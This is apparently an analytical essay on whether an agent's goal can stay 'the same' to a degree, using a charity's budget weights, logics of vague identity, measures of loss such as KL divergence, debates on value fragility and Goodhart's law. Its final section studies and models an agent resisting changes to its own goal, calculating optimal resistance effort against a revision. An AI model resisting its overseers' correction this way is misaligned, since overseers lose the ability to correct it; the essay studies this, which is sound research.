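With the product rule, the match is the smaller degree divided by the larger. Saario finds it strange that 0.9 and 0.45 then match just as well as 0.002 and 0.001, although the first pair is much further apart. For a charity, this could be an advantage. Change A leaves the goal 0.83 the same and Change B leaves it only 0.05 the same, which suits someone who thinks it worse to nearly abolish a cause than to trim a large one. But closeness fails near zero. Cutting water from 0.0002 to 0.0001 halves the sameness, although it moves almost no money.

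### Two diagnoses

If each goal is 0.95 the same as the next, the premises of the paradox are nearly true, but the conclusion may be wholly false. Priest explained in 1998 why this reasoning is tempting. He calls an inference locally valid if making its premises true enough brings its conclusion as close to full truth as one likes. Chaining statements of identity is locally valid, but longer chains need truer premises. Under the Łukasiewicz rule, for example, twenty equal steps guarantee that the last goal is at least 0.9 the same as the first only if each step leaves the goal at least 0.995 the same. According to Priest, people mistake an inference that works over short distances for one that works over any distance.

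B. Jack Copeland proposed a different diagnosis in 1997. Classical logic accepts contraction, the principle that using a premise ten times has the same effect as using it once. Contraction fails in Łukasiewicz logic, where using "each goal is the same as the next" ten times lowers the conclusion's degree of truth ten times as much as using it once. According to Copeland, the paradox arises because people rely on contraction where it does not hold.

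Saario objects that the paradox doesn't need a repeated premise. The conclusion is still false if "the first goal is the same as the second" and "the second is the same as the third" are listed as separate premises. This objection seems decisive for changes of goal, since each revision is a separate event and may preserve the goal to a different degree. Priest's diagnosis works for both versions.

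### Evans's argument against vague identity

A critic may reply that identity cannot hold to a degree at all. The best-known argument for this comes from a very short article that Gareth Evans published in 1978. Williams (2006), in *Multiple actualities and ontically vague identity*, divides it into five steps. Applied to a goal, they are:

1. It is indeterminate whether the new goal is the old goal.
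2. So the new goal has the property of being indeterminately identical to the old goal.
3. It is not indeterminate whether the old goal is the old goal.
4. So the old goal does not have that property.
5. So the new goal is not the old goal.

The last step uses Leibniz's law, the principle that identical things share all their properties. If the argument works, a goal that seems only partly the same as the old one is a different goal.

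Priest's fuzzy theory blocks the last step by treating degree of identity as 1 minus distance. A property then obeys a graded form of Leibniz's law only if it is smooth, meaning that the degrees to which two things have it never differ by more than the distance between them. "Is indeterminately identical to the old goal" is not smooth, because it is wholly false of the old goal but wholly true of a goal that differs by a single dollar. Suppose Change B leaves the goal 0.525 the same. Then the two premises, 1 and 3, are wholly true, but "the new goal is not the old goal" is only 0.475 true.

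Saario agrees that Evans's argument fails, but thinks Priest's version of Leibniz's law is nearly empty. Priest never gives a distance for ships or cars, so his version amounts to the claim that the law holds for the properties for which it holds. Saario instead chooses the properties first and uses Valverde's theorem to define identity in terms of them. The law then holds automatically for the chosen properties and remains locally valid for more complicated ones. "Is indeterminately identical to the old goal" is not one of the chosen properties, because its definition already uses identity.

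However, someone has to choose the properties, and the degree of sameness depends on that choice. If the list includes "gives water at least a twentieth" as a yes-or-no property, sameness drops to 0 as water passes 0.05, and the sharp line between refinement and replacement returns. If the list includes every possible property, each goal is the same only as itself, and if the list is empty, all goals are the same. This is the earlier problem of deciding which respects are relevant to closeness, and Saario leaves it to metaphysicians.

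Other replies to Evans do not use degrees. Priest (2021), in *Evans' Argument and Vague Objects*, counts a statement as determinately true if it is true on every way of making vague things precise. Two vague goals may become the same precise goal on one such way and different precise goals on another. On the first, it is true that the new goal is the old one, but not determinately true. Replacing one name with the other inside "determinately" can therefore turn a truth into a falsehood, and Evans's last step depends on such a replacement. Priest adds that Evans must also assume that whether something is indeterminate is never itself indeterminate in order to get from "the new goal is not the old goal" to a contradiction. Someone who thinks the boundaries of vagueness are vague will reject this assumption. Van Rooij instead explains, in *Being tolerant about identity?*, that a logic that accepts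 tolerance can allow vague identity statements and still keep Leibniz's law valid.

Williams describes a simpler response, which places the vagueness in names. Many slightly different lumps of rock are equally good candidates for what "Kilimanjaro" refers to, so it may be indeterminate whether Kilimanjaro is one particular lump, although no lump is indeterminately identical to any other. Williams does not accept this as an answer to Evans, who was asking whether the world itself is vague. But it may be enough for goals, because a degree theory of goals doesn't require the world to be vague, and a phrase such as "the charity's goal" could easily have several candidates for what it refers to.

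### Smith's argument

Smith accepts that almost every other relation can be vague but denies that identity can. According to Saario, Smith's argument begins from the claim that we make clear sense of something only if we can model it in set theory. Every set comes with a precise identity relation, because specifying the set settles which of its members are distinct. One can define a vague relation on those members, but it will differ from the identity relation the set already has.

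In the budget example, we must list water weights of 0.100 and 0.099 as two budgets before we can calculate that the goals they give are 0.995 the same. By Smith's standard these are two goals, so 0.995 measures something other than whether they are identical.

Priest had anticipated the objection and thought it begged the question, because his model never applies precise identity to the objects themselves. Smith answers that even the condition $d(x,x) = 0$ uses precise identity, since both occurrences of $x$ must stand for the same thing. In a later book (2008), Priest concedes that his fuzzy relation differs from the precise one, but denies that this makes the precise one the real notion of identity.

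Saario gives two further replies. The first is that every fuzzy notion has a precise model. For example, a fuzzy heap can be modeled as a function that assigns an exact number to each pile of grain. If having a precise model disqualified vague identity, that would threaten the whole fuzzy approach. Smith can answer this, because a model of identity already contains precise identity, whereas a model of heaps doesn't already contain a precise relation of being a heap.

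The second reply is stronger. Identity in Smith's sense is settled once we list the objects, so it cannot be what puzzles people about Theseus's ship. We must determine whether the ship survives a new plank before we know how many ships to list.

For goals, it seems best to accept both Smith's conclusion and Saario's complaint. Strict identity has no degrees, but people who ask whether a goal is still the same rarely mean strict identity. Priest's 2021 paper gives another reason to think so. Besides the relation that can be indeterminate, Priest defines a stricter one that never is: two vague things are the same if they have exactly the same sharpenings. In his example, Australia is not New Holland, because early European explorers used the second name without knowing that Tasmania existed. By this test, Change A produces a different goal, since the old goal had many sharpenings and the new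 one has only one. No refinement that narrows a goal would leave it the same, even though refinement was supposed to be the clearest case of keeping a goal.

Strict identity is also symmetric, and keeping a goal is not, since undoing a refinement is not itself a refinement.

### Similarity and succession

In 1785 Thomas Reid distinguished strict identity from a looser kind. He wrote that the identity of a person "admits of no degrees", whereas bodies have only what we call identity "for the conveniency of speech". Olson (2006), in *Imperfect Identity*, explains that Reid believed nothing can survive the loss of a part. On this view, a church that loses a stone is strictly a new object, though it is useful to go on calling it the same church. Reid thought that a person has no parts to lose and so persists completely or not at all.

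A goal with three weights is more like a church than like a person in Reid's sense. So someone can accept everything Reid says about persons and still hold that goals change by degrees. An agent may remain strictly the same while its goal becomes a different one.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit also treats the survival of persons as a matter of degree. He uses "psychological connectedness" for the links of memory, intention, belief and desire between a person at one time and a person at another. Connectedness comes in degrees because there can be more or fewer links. It is strong if the number of links over any day is at least half the number that hold over every day in the lives of nearly all actual people. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness, so a man of eighty may be continuous with a boy of eight despite having very few direct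 links to him. Parfit argues that connectedness and continuity are what matter in survival, even without strict identity.

The same distinction applies to goals, so "the same goal" can loosely mean either a similar goal, which requires nearly the same things, or a successor, which came from the old goal through a chain of acceptable changes. After ten years, the charity that drifts toward clean water by 5 per cent a year has a successor of its first goal that is only half the same. If an unrelated foundation happened to adopt the charity's original weights, its goal would be perfectly similar to the charity's first goal but not a successor of it.

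The distances measure similarity, and graded transitivity shows how much similarity a chain of succession guarantees. Similarity also handles division better than strict identity does. Suppose the charity splits in two. One half moves 5 per cent of its budget from medicine to schooling, and the other moves 5 per cent from schooling to medicine. The two new goals cannot both be strictly identical to the original, because they differ from each other. But each can be 0.95 the same as the original, and the Łukasiewicz rule then implies that they are at least 0.90 the same as each other. $S_1$ gives a value of 0.90.

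Olson thinks that people who call identity a matter of degree are really talking about some other relation, and that they usually need a controversial theory of what objects are. One such theory says that "today's church" could refer to any of many objects, each with a different history. The theory then needs infinitely many dog-like things, each ending at a slightly different moment, to explain how a dog can gradually go out of existence over six hours. This is hard to accept about dogs, but a similar assumption about goals is much easier to accept, because every possible set of weights is already part of the model and nobody minds if there are infinitely many of them.

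Olson also argues against the idea that people can decide questions of identity. A patient about to have a painful operation would not be reassured if the Queen declared that someone else would feel the pain. By the same reasoning, a board can vote on how to use the words "same goal", but a vote that the goal is unchanged would not restore the money for wells.

### What the looser reading gives up

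Reading "same goal" as similarity or succession avoids the objections of Evans and Smith, but it loses some of what identity would guarantee. If the new goal were strictly the old one, everything true of the old goal would be true of it, including that the donors had agreed to it. Much less is guaranteed to be true of a goal that is 0.95 the same. Its smooth properties change by at most 0.05, so if it was wholly true that the charity gives generously to medicine, and generosity is smooth, this is still at least 0.95 true. But a yes-or-no property can disappear at the smallest step, as "water gets at least a twentieth" does when water's share falls from 0.050 to 0.049. If donors made that property a condition of giving, a high degree of sameness does not ensure that the condition is still met.

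The looser reading also allows several goals to be equally good successors to the original. If the charity splits evenly, the degrees of sameness don't determine which half should keep a bequest to "the charity's purpose". Strict identity would allow at most one successor, but it wouldn't help anyone identify it in this case.

The most important thing the looser reading loses is an explanation of why sameness should matter. Williams notes that whether it is just to imprison an old man for a crime of his youth may depend on whether he really is the person who committed it, and he doubts that anything ethically deep could depend on how we decide to use a word. Under the looser reading, the degree to which a goal survives depends partly on which properties we decided to count. If an agent resists a change because the new goal would be only 0.6 the same, we can ask why those properties deserve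 protection, and the number alone is not a reason. The charity's founder can give a better reason if she can point to the villages that would lose their wells.

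## How much the old goal loses to a nearby goal

The loss to the old goal is how much worse the outcome of pursuing the new goal is than the best available outcome, by the old goal's standard. It quantifies the founder's complaint about the wells.

### A limit on the loss

Let $U$ be the old utility function and $U'$ the new one. Let $\pi^*$ be the best available policy by the old standard and $\pi'$ the best by the new. The loss is

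$$L = U(\pi^*) - U(\pi').$$

Suppose that $U$ and $U'$ differ by at most $e$ on every available policy. Then

$$U(\pi^*) \;\le\; U'(\pi^*) + e \;\le\; U'(\pi') + e \;\le\; U(\pi') + 2e,$$

so the loss is at most $2e$. The middle step holds because $\pi'$ is the best policy by the new standard, and the other two hold because the functions are never more than $e$ apart. The loss reaches $2e$ when the new goal underrates the old favorite by $e$ and overrates a rival by $e$.

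Suppose an agent collects rewards with discount factor $\gamma$, and the old and new rewards differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every step. A policy's total reward then differs by at most $\varepsilon(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ between the two. Measured by the old reward, the best policy for the new reward therefore falls short of the best policy for the old one by at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the rewards differ by at most 0.01 per step, the loss is at most 2.

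Like EPIC's bound on regret, this bound guarantees that the loss approaches zero as the change in the goal approaches zero. This establishes continuity only at zero change. Once the goal has moved some distance, a small further change can still make the loss jump.

### All the money for one cause

Suppose a charity has only two causes, medicine and water, and its utility is linear. If medicine gets a share $x$ of the money, the result has a value of $0.9x + 0.1(1-x)$ under the old goal. An agent with a linear goal gives all the money to the cause with the greater weight.

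If someone lowers medicine's weight from 0.9 to 0.51, medicine still gets all the money and the old goal loses nothing. At 0.49, water gets all the money, and the outcome's value by the old standard falls from 0.9 to 0.1. That loss of 0.8 is the most this goal can lose, so lowering the weight further, even to zero, adds nothing to it. The limit of $2e$ still holds because, just below a weight of one half, the old and new functions differ by at most slightly more than 0.4, which makes the limit slightly more than 0.8.

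The size of the jump depends on how much the old goal favored medicine. If medicine's original weight was 0.51, lowering it to 0.49 also moves the whole budget, but the old goal loses only 0.02. In the earlier example, where medicine and schooling had weights of 0.451 and 0.449, the old goal loses only 0.002 when the budget moves from medicine to schooling. Both losses are small because the old goal weighted the two causes almost equally.

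The jump also requires an agent that always picks its top option. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, a post on research at Dovetail Research, uses a model called a Boltzmann optimizer, which shifts probability toward higher-scoring options more strongly as its power increases. In the usual version, an option's probability is proportional to its starting probability times $e^{\beta \times \text{score}}$, where $\beta$ is the power. Suppose the agent must give all the money to one of two causes and starts out equally likely to choose either.

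| Medicine's new weight | Expected loss, $\beta = 10$ | Expected loss, $\beta = 1000$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.36 | almost 0 |
| 0.49 | 0.44 | almost 0.8 |

With the weaker optimizer, the old goal's loss is nearly continuous, but the loss at 0.51 is larger than it would be with the stronger optimizer, which would cause almost none there.

### When every cause needs some money

The original budget behaves differently because the charity divides its money in proportion to its weights. This is the best policy if each cause benefits less from each extra dollar in a particular way:

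$$U(x) = 0.6\ln x_m + 0.3\ln x_s + 0.1\ln x_w,$$

where $x_m$, $x_s$ and $x_w$ are the shares of the budget that medicine, schooling and water receive. An extra dollar for medicine is worth $0.6/x_m$, and similarly for the others. At the best budget these values must be equal, since otherwise the charity could gain by moving a dollar, so the shares must equal the weights.

Now let $p$ stand for the old weights and $q$ for the new ones. The new goal spends according to $q$, and the old goal loses

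$$L = \sum_i p_i \ln p_i - \sum_i p_i \ln q_i = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure from information theory of how poorly one set of proportions approximates another. It is about 0.0054 for Change A and 0.210 for Change B. Change B moves less than twice as much money as Change A, but the loss under the old goal is about 39 times as large.

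On this utility function, a loss of $L$ is as bad as throwing away a fraction $1 - e^{-L}$ of the money and spending the rest perfectly. With a budget of one million dollars, Change A is as bad as losing 5,400 dollars. Change B is as bad as losing 189,000 dollars, although it moves only 95,000.

Nearly all of Change B's cost comes from water. The next table keeps schooling at 0.3 and gives medicine whatever water loses.

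| Water's new weight | Distance from central weights | Loss | Equivalent share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.021 | 2.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.146 | 13.6% |
| 0.001 | 0.099 | 0.369 | 30.8% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0999 | 0.598 | 45.0% |
| 0 | 0.1 | infinite | 100% |

Between the second row and the fourth, the distance grows by about a tenth and the loss quadruples. At a water weight of zero the loss is infinite, because under the old goal it is worth giving up everything else to avoid leaving water with nothing. But the loss does not jump where refinement ends. It is 0.020 at a water weight of 0.051 and 0.022 at 0.049.

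The distance sets a minimum for the loss but no maximum. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, the loss from moving a share $d$ of the budget is at least $2d^2$. This minimum is 0.005 for Change A and 0.018 for Change B. The actual loss is only slightly above the minimum for Change A, but over eleven times the minimum for Change B. The $2e$ limit doesn't help here either, because any change in the weights makes the two utility functions differ without limit on budgets that give a cause almost nothing. If every cause must receive at least half a per cent, $e$ for Change B is about 0.50, so the limit is about 1.00, almost five times the actual loss. Sound measures of distance such as STARC limit the loss, but only as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies, and that gap is infinite when a cause can get nothing.

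With linear utility, neither change to the three weights would cause any loss by the old goal's measure. Medicine keeps the greatest weight after either change, so it would still receive the whole budget. The weights alone are therefore not enough to predict how much the old goal will lose from a change.

### Which old goal?

These calculations treat the central weights as the old goal, although the goal was vague. As noted earlier, the weights (0.45, 0.35, 0.20) lie further from the center than Change B does, even though they are an admissible sharpening. Loss gives a more sensible ordering. Judged by the central weights, moving to (0.45, 0.35, 0.20) loses 0.057, the most that any refinement loses, and Change B loses nearly four times as much.

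We can also use each admissible sharpening in turn as the standard. The loss from Change A then ranges from 0 to 0.056, and the loss from Change B from 0.071 to 0.577. The ranges don't overlap, so Change B is worse whichever sharpening best represents what the founder meant. This result is stronger than the one from the distances, but it depends on the logarithmic utility function.

The loss also depends on the direction of the change. If the charity had started with Change B's weights and moved to the central ones, its old goal would have lost 0.085 instead of 0.210. The loss is smaller in this direction because restoring the neglected cause takes only a little from causes that have plenty, whereas Change B takes nearly everything the neglected cause had.

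### Is value fragile?

People have long disagreed about whether an advanced AI that pursues a nearby goal could produce almost nothing of value by the old goal's standard. In *Value is Fragile*, Eliezer Yudkowsky claims that a future not shaped by a goal system that reliably inherits human morals in detail "will contain almost nothing of worth". He imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but doesn't dislike boredom, so it replays one perfect experience until the end of time. Another mind wants to feel that it has made a discovery or found love, but doesn't care whether it really has. He also describes an agent that makes real discoveries in a universe where nobody is conscious to enjoy them, though he is less sure that this is possible. "Not every single blow will shatter all value," he writes, but he thinks more than one possible single blow would.

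Each of these minds has dropped a value entirely, like a charity that sets water's weight to zero. The logarithmic budget makes this a disaster because its parts in effect multiply. Maximizing $U$ is the same as maximizing $x_m^{0.6}\,x_s^{0.3}\,x_w^{0.1}$, which is zero if any cause gets nothing. Other functions with the same best budget are much more forgiving. Consider

$$\sqrt{0.6\,x_m} + \sqrt{0.3\,x_s} + \sqrt{0.1\,x_w}.$$

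This also reaches its maximum of 1 when the shares equal the central weights. If the new goal drops water and divides the money two to one between medicine and schooling, the value falls to 0.949, a loss of about 5 per cent for the old goal.

Yudkowsky's examples depend on a judgment that human values multiply, at least for boredom, real contact with the world and consciousness, so that losing one of these destroys the worth of the rest. Many people share this judgment. Others think that endless repeated bliss, or a happy life inside a simulation, would still be worth a great deal even without the missing value.

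Critics also doubt that real mistakes would look like this. Someone describing a face might forget the nose, but image generators that learn from photographs hardly ever produce a face without one. A system that learns human values from examples might likewise get many details slightly wrong without leaving out anything important. The usual reply is that producing a typical face is different from searching for the image that a network scores most highly. When researchers run such a search, they often get noise and strange patterns that no person would recognize. This reply seems right, but it means the danger depends on how hard the agent searches as well as on how good its description is.

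The loss $L$ also depends on the assumption that the new goal directs all action from now on. If people can notice the results and keep correcting the system, the outcome depends on whether they correct it faster than its influence grows, and we can't work that out from the distance between the goals.

### Fragile to what?

Some of the disagreement disappears if one defines fragility as how much worse the outcome gets under a specified change to the goal, given a specified way of acting on it. The same flawed description of human values may be disastrous in an agent that maximizes it and fairly safe in a quantilizer, which picks at random from the options it scores in, say, the top few per cent. People who argue only about whether value is fragile may therefore be imagining different systems.

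Defenders of a distance measure would rather leave the agent out of the analysis. They ask which measures ensure that, after a small change to a utility function, the best outcomes under the new function are still nearly best under the original, whatever constraints limit what can happen. A single answer could apply to many situations, and the situation would then determine which measure to use. If a single AI shaped the whole future, the relevant distance might depend on which outcomes are similar according to the AI's own concepts, and these could differ greatly from the outcomes that people find similar.

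The $2e$ limit depends only on the two utility functions and the list of available policies, so a guarantee based on distance can hold across situations. But the guarantee assumes that the agent fully maximizes its goal. In the Boltzmann example, the same small change can cause a loss of 0.36 or almost none, depending on how strongly the agent optimizes, so no distance between goals is enough to predict the loss.

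A careful version of the fragility claim is that if two agents' values would still differ slightly after full reflection, a future intensely optimized for one would be nearly worthless to the other. A separate claim is that people whose values differ slightly now would still differ after reflection. Together, these claims imply that almost anyone else's ideal future would be nearly worthless to you. Few people believe this about their friends. If they are right, either reflection brings people's values together or small differences in values are often harmless.

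The fragility claim has clear exceptions. If an agent's goal changes from making at least one paperclip to making as many as possible, the old goal loses nothing, although the reverse change loses almost everything. Most futures that contain no minds would satisfy a goal of only preventing suffering.

Even a slight concern for the old goal can greatly reduce its loss. Suppose the agent that drops water and splits the money two to one gives 5 per cent of its concern to how well things go by the old logarithmic standard. Water's weight is then 0.005, and the old goal's loss falls from infinity to 0.209, about the same as for Change B. This reduction depends on the agent understanding the old goal well enough to serve it.

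### Keeping every value and still losing

*Formalizing the fragility of values* gives simple examples of small changes to a goal that have large and small effects. Putting a minus sign in front of a utility function is about the smallest possible edit, and optimizing the result leads to the worst possible outcome. But if something like a convex loss function represents the values, a slight change in its parameters moves the best outcome only slightly. The note also presents, as a belief to investigate, the view that a sizable share of realistic approximations to human values would lead to catastrophe and a sizable share would not.

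*When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* reports theorems about which tests would screen out the dangerous approximations. In its model, each state of the world has a human value between 0 and 1, and an agent has its own value function, which has passed some test of similarity to the human one. The agent's function counts as catastrophic only if every optimizer, from every starting distribution, drives the expected human value to zero as the optimizer's power grows. The results therefore leave out functions that would be disastrous under only some optimizers.

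One test limits how many states the agent may misjudge. In the post's example, an agent controls two railway switches, and people value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0. The last setting makes two trains crash. The agent agrees with people about the first three settings but values the crash at 1, so it passes a test that allows one error in four. A looser test can still exclude every catastrophic function only if people regard few states as perfect.

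or so one might expect. The theorem gives the opposite result. The more states people regard as perfect, the looser the test can be, because a catastrophic function has to misjudge every one of them.

Another test, for a continuous world, limits the probability that the agent's value function differs from the human one by more than a set amount. However strict the limit, some catastrophic function passes. One example is the human value function with a very tall, thin spike added at the worst possible state. The spike is so narrow that random sampling almost never finds it, but a strong optimizer reaches it. The post acknowledges that this function is unnatural and that the theorem doesn't show how likely training is to produce anything like it.

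The result that matters most for changes of weight is about an agent that keeps every value. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), the full paper behind the post, people care about several attributes, and the agent's goal also increases with every one of them, but it may trade them off at different rates. Suppose human value is $2a + b$ and the agent's is $a + 2b$. How much this costs depends on what is possible:

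- If $a$ and $b$ must add up to 1, people would choose all $a$, worth 2 to them. The agent chooses all $b$, worth 1, so half the value is gone.
- If instead $a^2 + b^2$ can be at most 1, the best outcome is worth 2.24 to people and the agent's choice is worth 1.79, a loss of a fifth.

The theorem covers any bounded set of possibilities. If no attribute of an outcome can increase without another decreasing, then that outcome is the top choice of some goal that increases with every attribute. The worst such goal therefore loses as much of the old goal's value as the worst of these outcomes does. The post describes a hypothetical restaurant agent that cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

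A goal of this kind can lead to the worst outcome only if no other outcome is better on every attribute or worse on every attribute. If the charity must spend its whole budget, every division of the money meets this condition. If it may leave money in the bank, spending nothing is worse than any other choice, and the charity would not choose it under any goal that gives weight to all three causes.

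The post adapts earlier work by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who studied agents that ignore some attributes altogether and found that these agents sacrifice whatever they ignore. A reader of their paper objected that it assumes every improvement makes something else worse, which rules out simple gains in efficiency. Where such gains exist, an agent can pursue its own goal for a while without taking anything from the old one.

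A test that requires the agent's values to be close to the human ones in every state does exclude the worst functions. The $2e$ limit depends on this condition. According to the post, probably nobody could enforce it, because a change in one tiny region can greatly increase the largest difference between two functions. Nobody can check a learned goal in every possible situation, whereas the charity can check its three weights directly.

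### Rare errors and strong optimization

When the difference between two goals has no fixed limit, the old goal's loss depends on how often large differences occur. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* studies this through Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. An option's true value is $V$, but the agent sees only a score $V + X$, where $X$ is an independent error. The agent optimizes by keeping only the options that score above some threshold, and a higher threshold means stronger optimization.

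If $V$ and $X$ both follow the same bell curve, on average half of any high score is real. Very large errors are too rare to account for the whole score. A result at least five standard deviations above the mean is less than a hundredth as common as one at least four above.

Errors with a heavy tail behave differently, because extreme values become rarer much more slowly. Suppose projects' true values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and one application in 10,000 contains a typing mistake that adds 100 to its score. Among projects that score above 2, nearly all are good, and their average true value is about 2.4. Among those that score above 5, more than 99 per cent are typing mistakes, and the average true value is about 0.01. A stricter standard has selected worse projects. (This error is not strictly heavy-tailed, since it never exceeds 100, but it has the same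 effect up to that point.)

The post describes two cases as the threshold rises. If the error is heavy-tailed in a slightly strengthened sense, and the tail of $V$ is sufficiently lighter, the expected true value approaches that of a random option. If the error's tail falls faster than an exponential, the expected true value grows without bound, provided that $V$ is also unbounded. An error that never exceeds some fixed $e$ belongs to the second case, which is consistent with the $2e$ limit.

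*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) finds the same division in a setting closer to how developers train language models. Developers often reward a model for a high score but penalize it for moving away from its earlier behavior, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. (Here the divergence compares two policies, while in the budget it measured a loss.) With heavy-tailed errors, some policies earn arbitrarily high rewards despite the penalty, while their true value stays about where it started. With light-tailed errors that are independent of true value, the best policy under the penalty has a higher true value than the starting point, and that value can be made arbitrarily large.

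Independence is a strong assumption, because ambitious plans tend to have larger effects and to be harder to judge, so large values and large errors may occur together. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* notes that if value and error are independent, the selected option is never worse on average than a random one, but if they are dependent, it can be worse even when the evaluator is right on average. Dependence can also help, as with a mathematical proof that is hard to find and easy to check. Training is also more complicated than discarding everything below a threshold. The theorems therefore can't be used to predict how much a particular system would lose, but they show that two new goals that typically differ from the old one by the same amount can lead to very different losses under strong optimization.

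### Equal distances, unequal stakes

Even when every cause keeps a fair share and there is no rare error for a strong optimizer to exploit, the loss isn't proportional to the distance. Moving 5 per cent of the original budget from medicine to schooling lowers the score on the old logarithmic goal by 0.006. Moving the same amount from medicine to water lowers it by 0.012, and from water to medicine by 0.021. The distance is 0.05 each time because every dollar moved counts equally.

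A distance can take this into account. For small changes, the loss is approximately

$$L \approx \tfrac12 \sum_i \frac{(q_i - p_i)^2}{p_i},$$

which gives more importance to changes in causes with little money. It also shows that halving a small change divides its cost by about four. The formula gives 0.0056 for Change A, close to the true 0.0054. For Change B it gives 0.051, a quarter of the true loss, because it describes conditions near the old weights and Change B has left water with almost nothing.

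Using the loss itself as the distance would avoid such errors, because the two would then be proportional by definition. But the loss breaks the triangle inequality, so the sum of the steps no longer limits the size of the whole change. If the charity moves from the central weights to Change B in 95 equal steps, and the loss from each step is measured by the goal just before it, the losses add up to about 0.0016, which is as bad as losing 1,600 dollars from a budget of a million. Measured by the original goal, the loss from the whole change is 0.210, which is as bad as losing 189,000 dollars from that budget.

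## When the expected loss produces graded resistance

Change B would cause a loss of 0.210 as measured by the old goal, so an agent that foresees the change seems to have a reason to prevent it. Whether it does depends on how it judges a future in which its goal has changed, and how hard it should try depends on what it would have to give up to prevent the change.

### Why agents would protect their goals

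In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect their utility functions from modification unless someone explicitly counteracts this tendency. He calls such tendencies "drives". Nick Bostrom later recast them as instrumental values, which would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. *Institutional AI* (2026) restates the argument that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later. An agent that wants paperclips should therefore prevent anyone from tampering with that goal (*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, 2025).

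*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* describes a stronger version, in which an agent devoted purely to maximizing its utility function would never knowingly take an action that would change that function. This is too strong, because if the new goal leads to the same actions, the agent loses nothing by the standard of the old one. Omohundro also allows for exceptional systems that would want to change their utility functions. For example, an agent facing blackmail might benefit from making itself hate giving in, as long as the blackmailers could see that it had done so.

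Agents with several goals complicate the argument. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that self-preservation can help with one of an agent's final goals without helping with all of them taken together. The same is true of preserving a goal. Suppose the director wants the charity to keep funding wells and also wants honest relations with its board. Fighting a revision may help the wells but damage those relations. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that an agent can value something, such as keeping its options open, without valuing it enough to cause a catastrophe for its sake. The convergence argument identifies a reason for an agent to resist, but doesn't establish how strong that reason is.

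### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goal. They distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for reasons). The convergence argument relies only on means-rationality. They argue that an agent can drop its goal without violating means-rationality, because by the time the goal goes unachieved, the agent no longer has it.

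In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She will lose this goal before the second day unless she presses a button on the first. She paints all day and doesn't press it. She stops painting the next day, but by then she no longer wants the wall blue, so she never neglects a goal while she has it.

The critic who tells this version, in an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, thinks Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall blue and keeping that goal is a necessary means to it. Southan and colleagues reply that keeping a goal is a special kind of means, because an agent that gives up a goal no longer has that goal when it fails to achieve it. The critic answers that the irrationality lies in not taking the necessary means rather than in the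 failure that follows. This seems right if Marian's goal is about the wall, since a half-painted wall is then worse by her present standard, even if she will want something else tomorrow.

In the discussion, Southan agrees that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, and claims only that giving it up is not irrational. Southan also finds it plausible that AI systems will protect their goals for other reasons, such as a resemblance to humans, but this would not show that every possible rational agent would do so.

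Much of the discussion concerns which goal should judge the future. Let $s_t$ be the state of the world at time $t$, $V_0$ the agent's present goal and $V_t$ the goal it will have at time $t$. One commenter contrasts two things an agent might maximize:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t V_0(s_t)\Big] \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t V_t(s_t)\Big].$$

An agent that maximizes the sum on the left protects its goal, while one that maximizes the sum on the right prefers a goal that is easy to achieve. With the logarithmic budget, the charity's best possible score by the goal it holds at the time is −0.90 at the central weights, −0.95 after Change A and −0.67 after Change B. If scores under different goals are comparable, the second kind of agent would resist Change A, the small refinement, and welcome Change B, which nearly eliminates water from the goal.

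Southan suggests that an agent might instead judge the future by its current goal but treat that goal's failure as irrelevant once the goal is gone. For such an agent, the loss from either change is zero. The timing problem therefore matters even to someone who thinks Marian is irrational, because the loss depends on what we assume about how agents value the time after a change. The calculations below assume that the agent judges the whole future by its present goal.

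### What resistance costs

Suppose the agent can choose any level of effort $r$ from 0 to 1. It then prevents the change with probability $r$ and pays a cost of $\tfrac{k}{2}r^2$. The cost rises faster than the effort because the agent uses the cheapest measures first, for instance writing to the board before suing it. If the change would cause a loss $L$, the agent minimizes

$$(1-r)L + \tfrac{k}{2}r^2.$$

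A little more effort saves $L$ and costs $kr$ per unit, so the best effort is $L/k$, or 1 if that is larger.

If $k$ is 0.5, full effort carries a penalty of 0.25, which is as bad as losing 22 per cent of the budget. The optimal effort is about 0.01 for Change A and 0.42 for Change B. On a budget of a million dollars, the agent accepts a penalty equivalent to losing 29 dollars to resist Change A and 43,000 dollars to resist Change B.

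This resistance is graded and does not depend on whether a change counts as refinement or replacement. With schooling at 0.3, the resistance effort is 0.040 when the water weight is 0.051 and 0.045 when it is 0.049.

Now suppose that resisting at all has a fixed cost of 0.02, such as a lawyer's fee. For losses up to $k$, the best effort saves $L^2/2k$ before the fee, so the agent resists only if

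$$L > \sqrt{2k \times 0.02} \approx 0.14.$$

The agent accepts Change A and resists Change B with an effort of 0.42, as before. Just above the threshold the best effort is 0.28, so the agent never resists with less effort than that. If schooling stays at 0.3, the agent accepts a water weight of 0.0106 but resists one of 0.0105 with an effort of 0.28, although the difference is only 100 dollars in a million. The lawyer's fee causes this jump, and no theory of vagueness can remove it.

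| Cost of effort $r$ | Effort against Change A | Effort against Change B |
|---|---|---|
| $0.25r^2$ | 0.01 | 0.42 |
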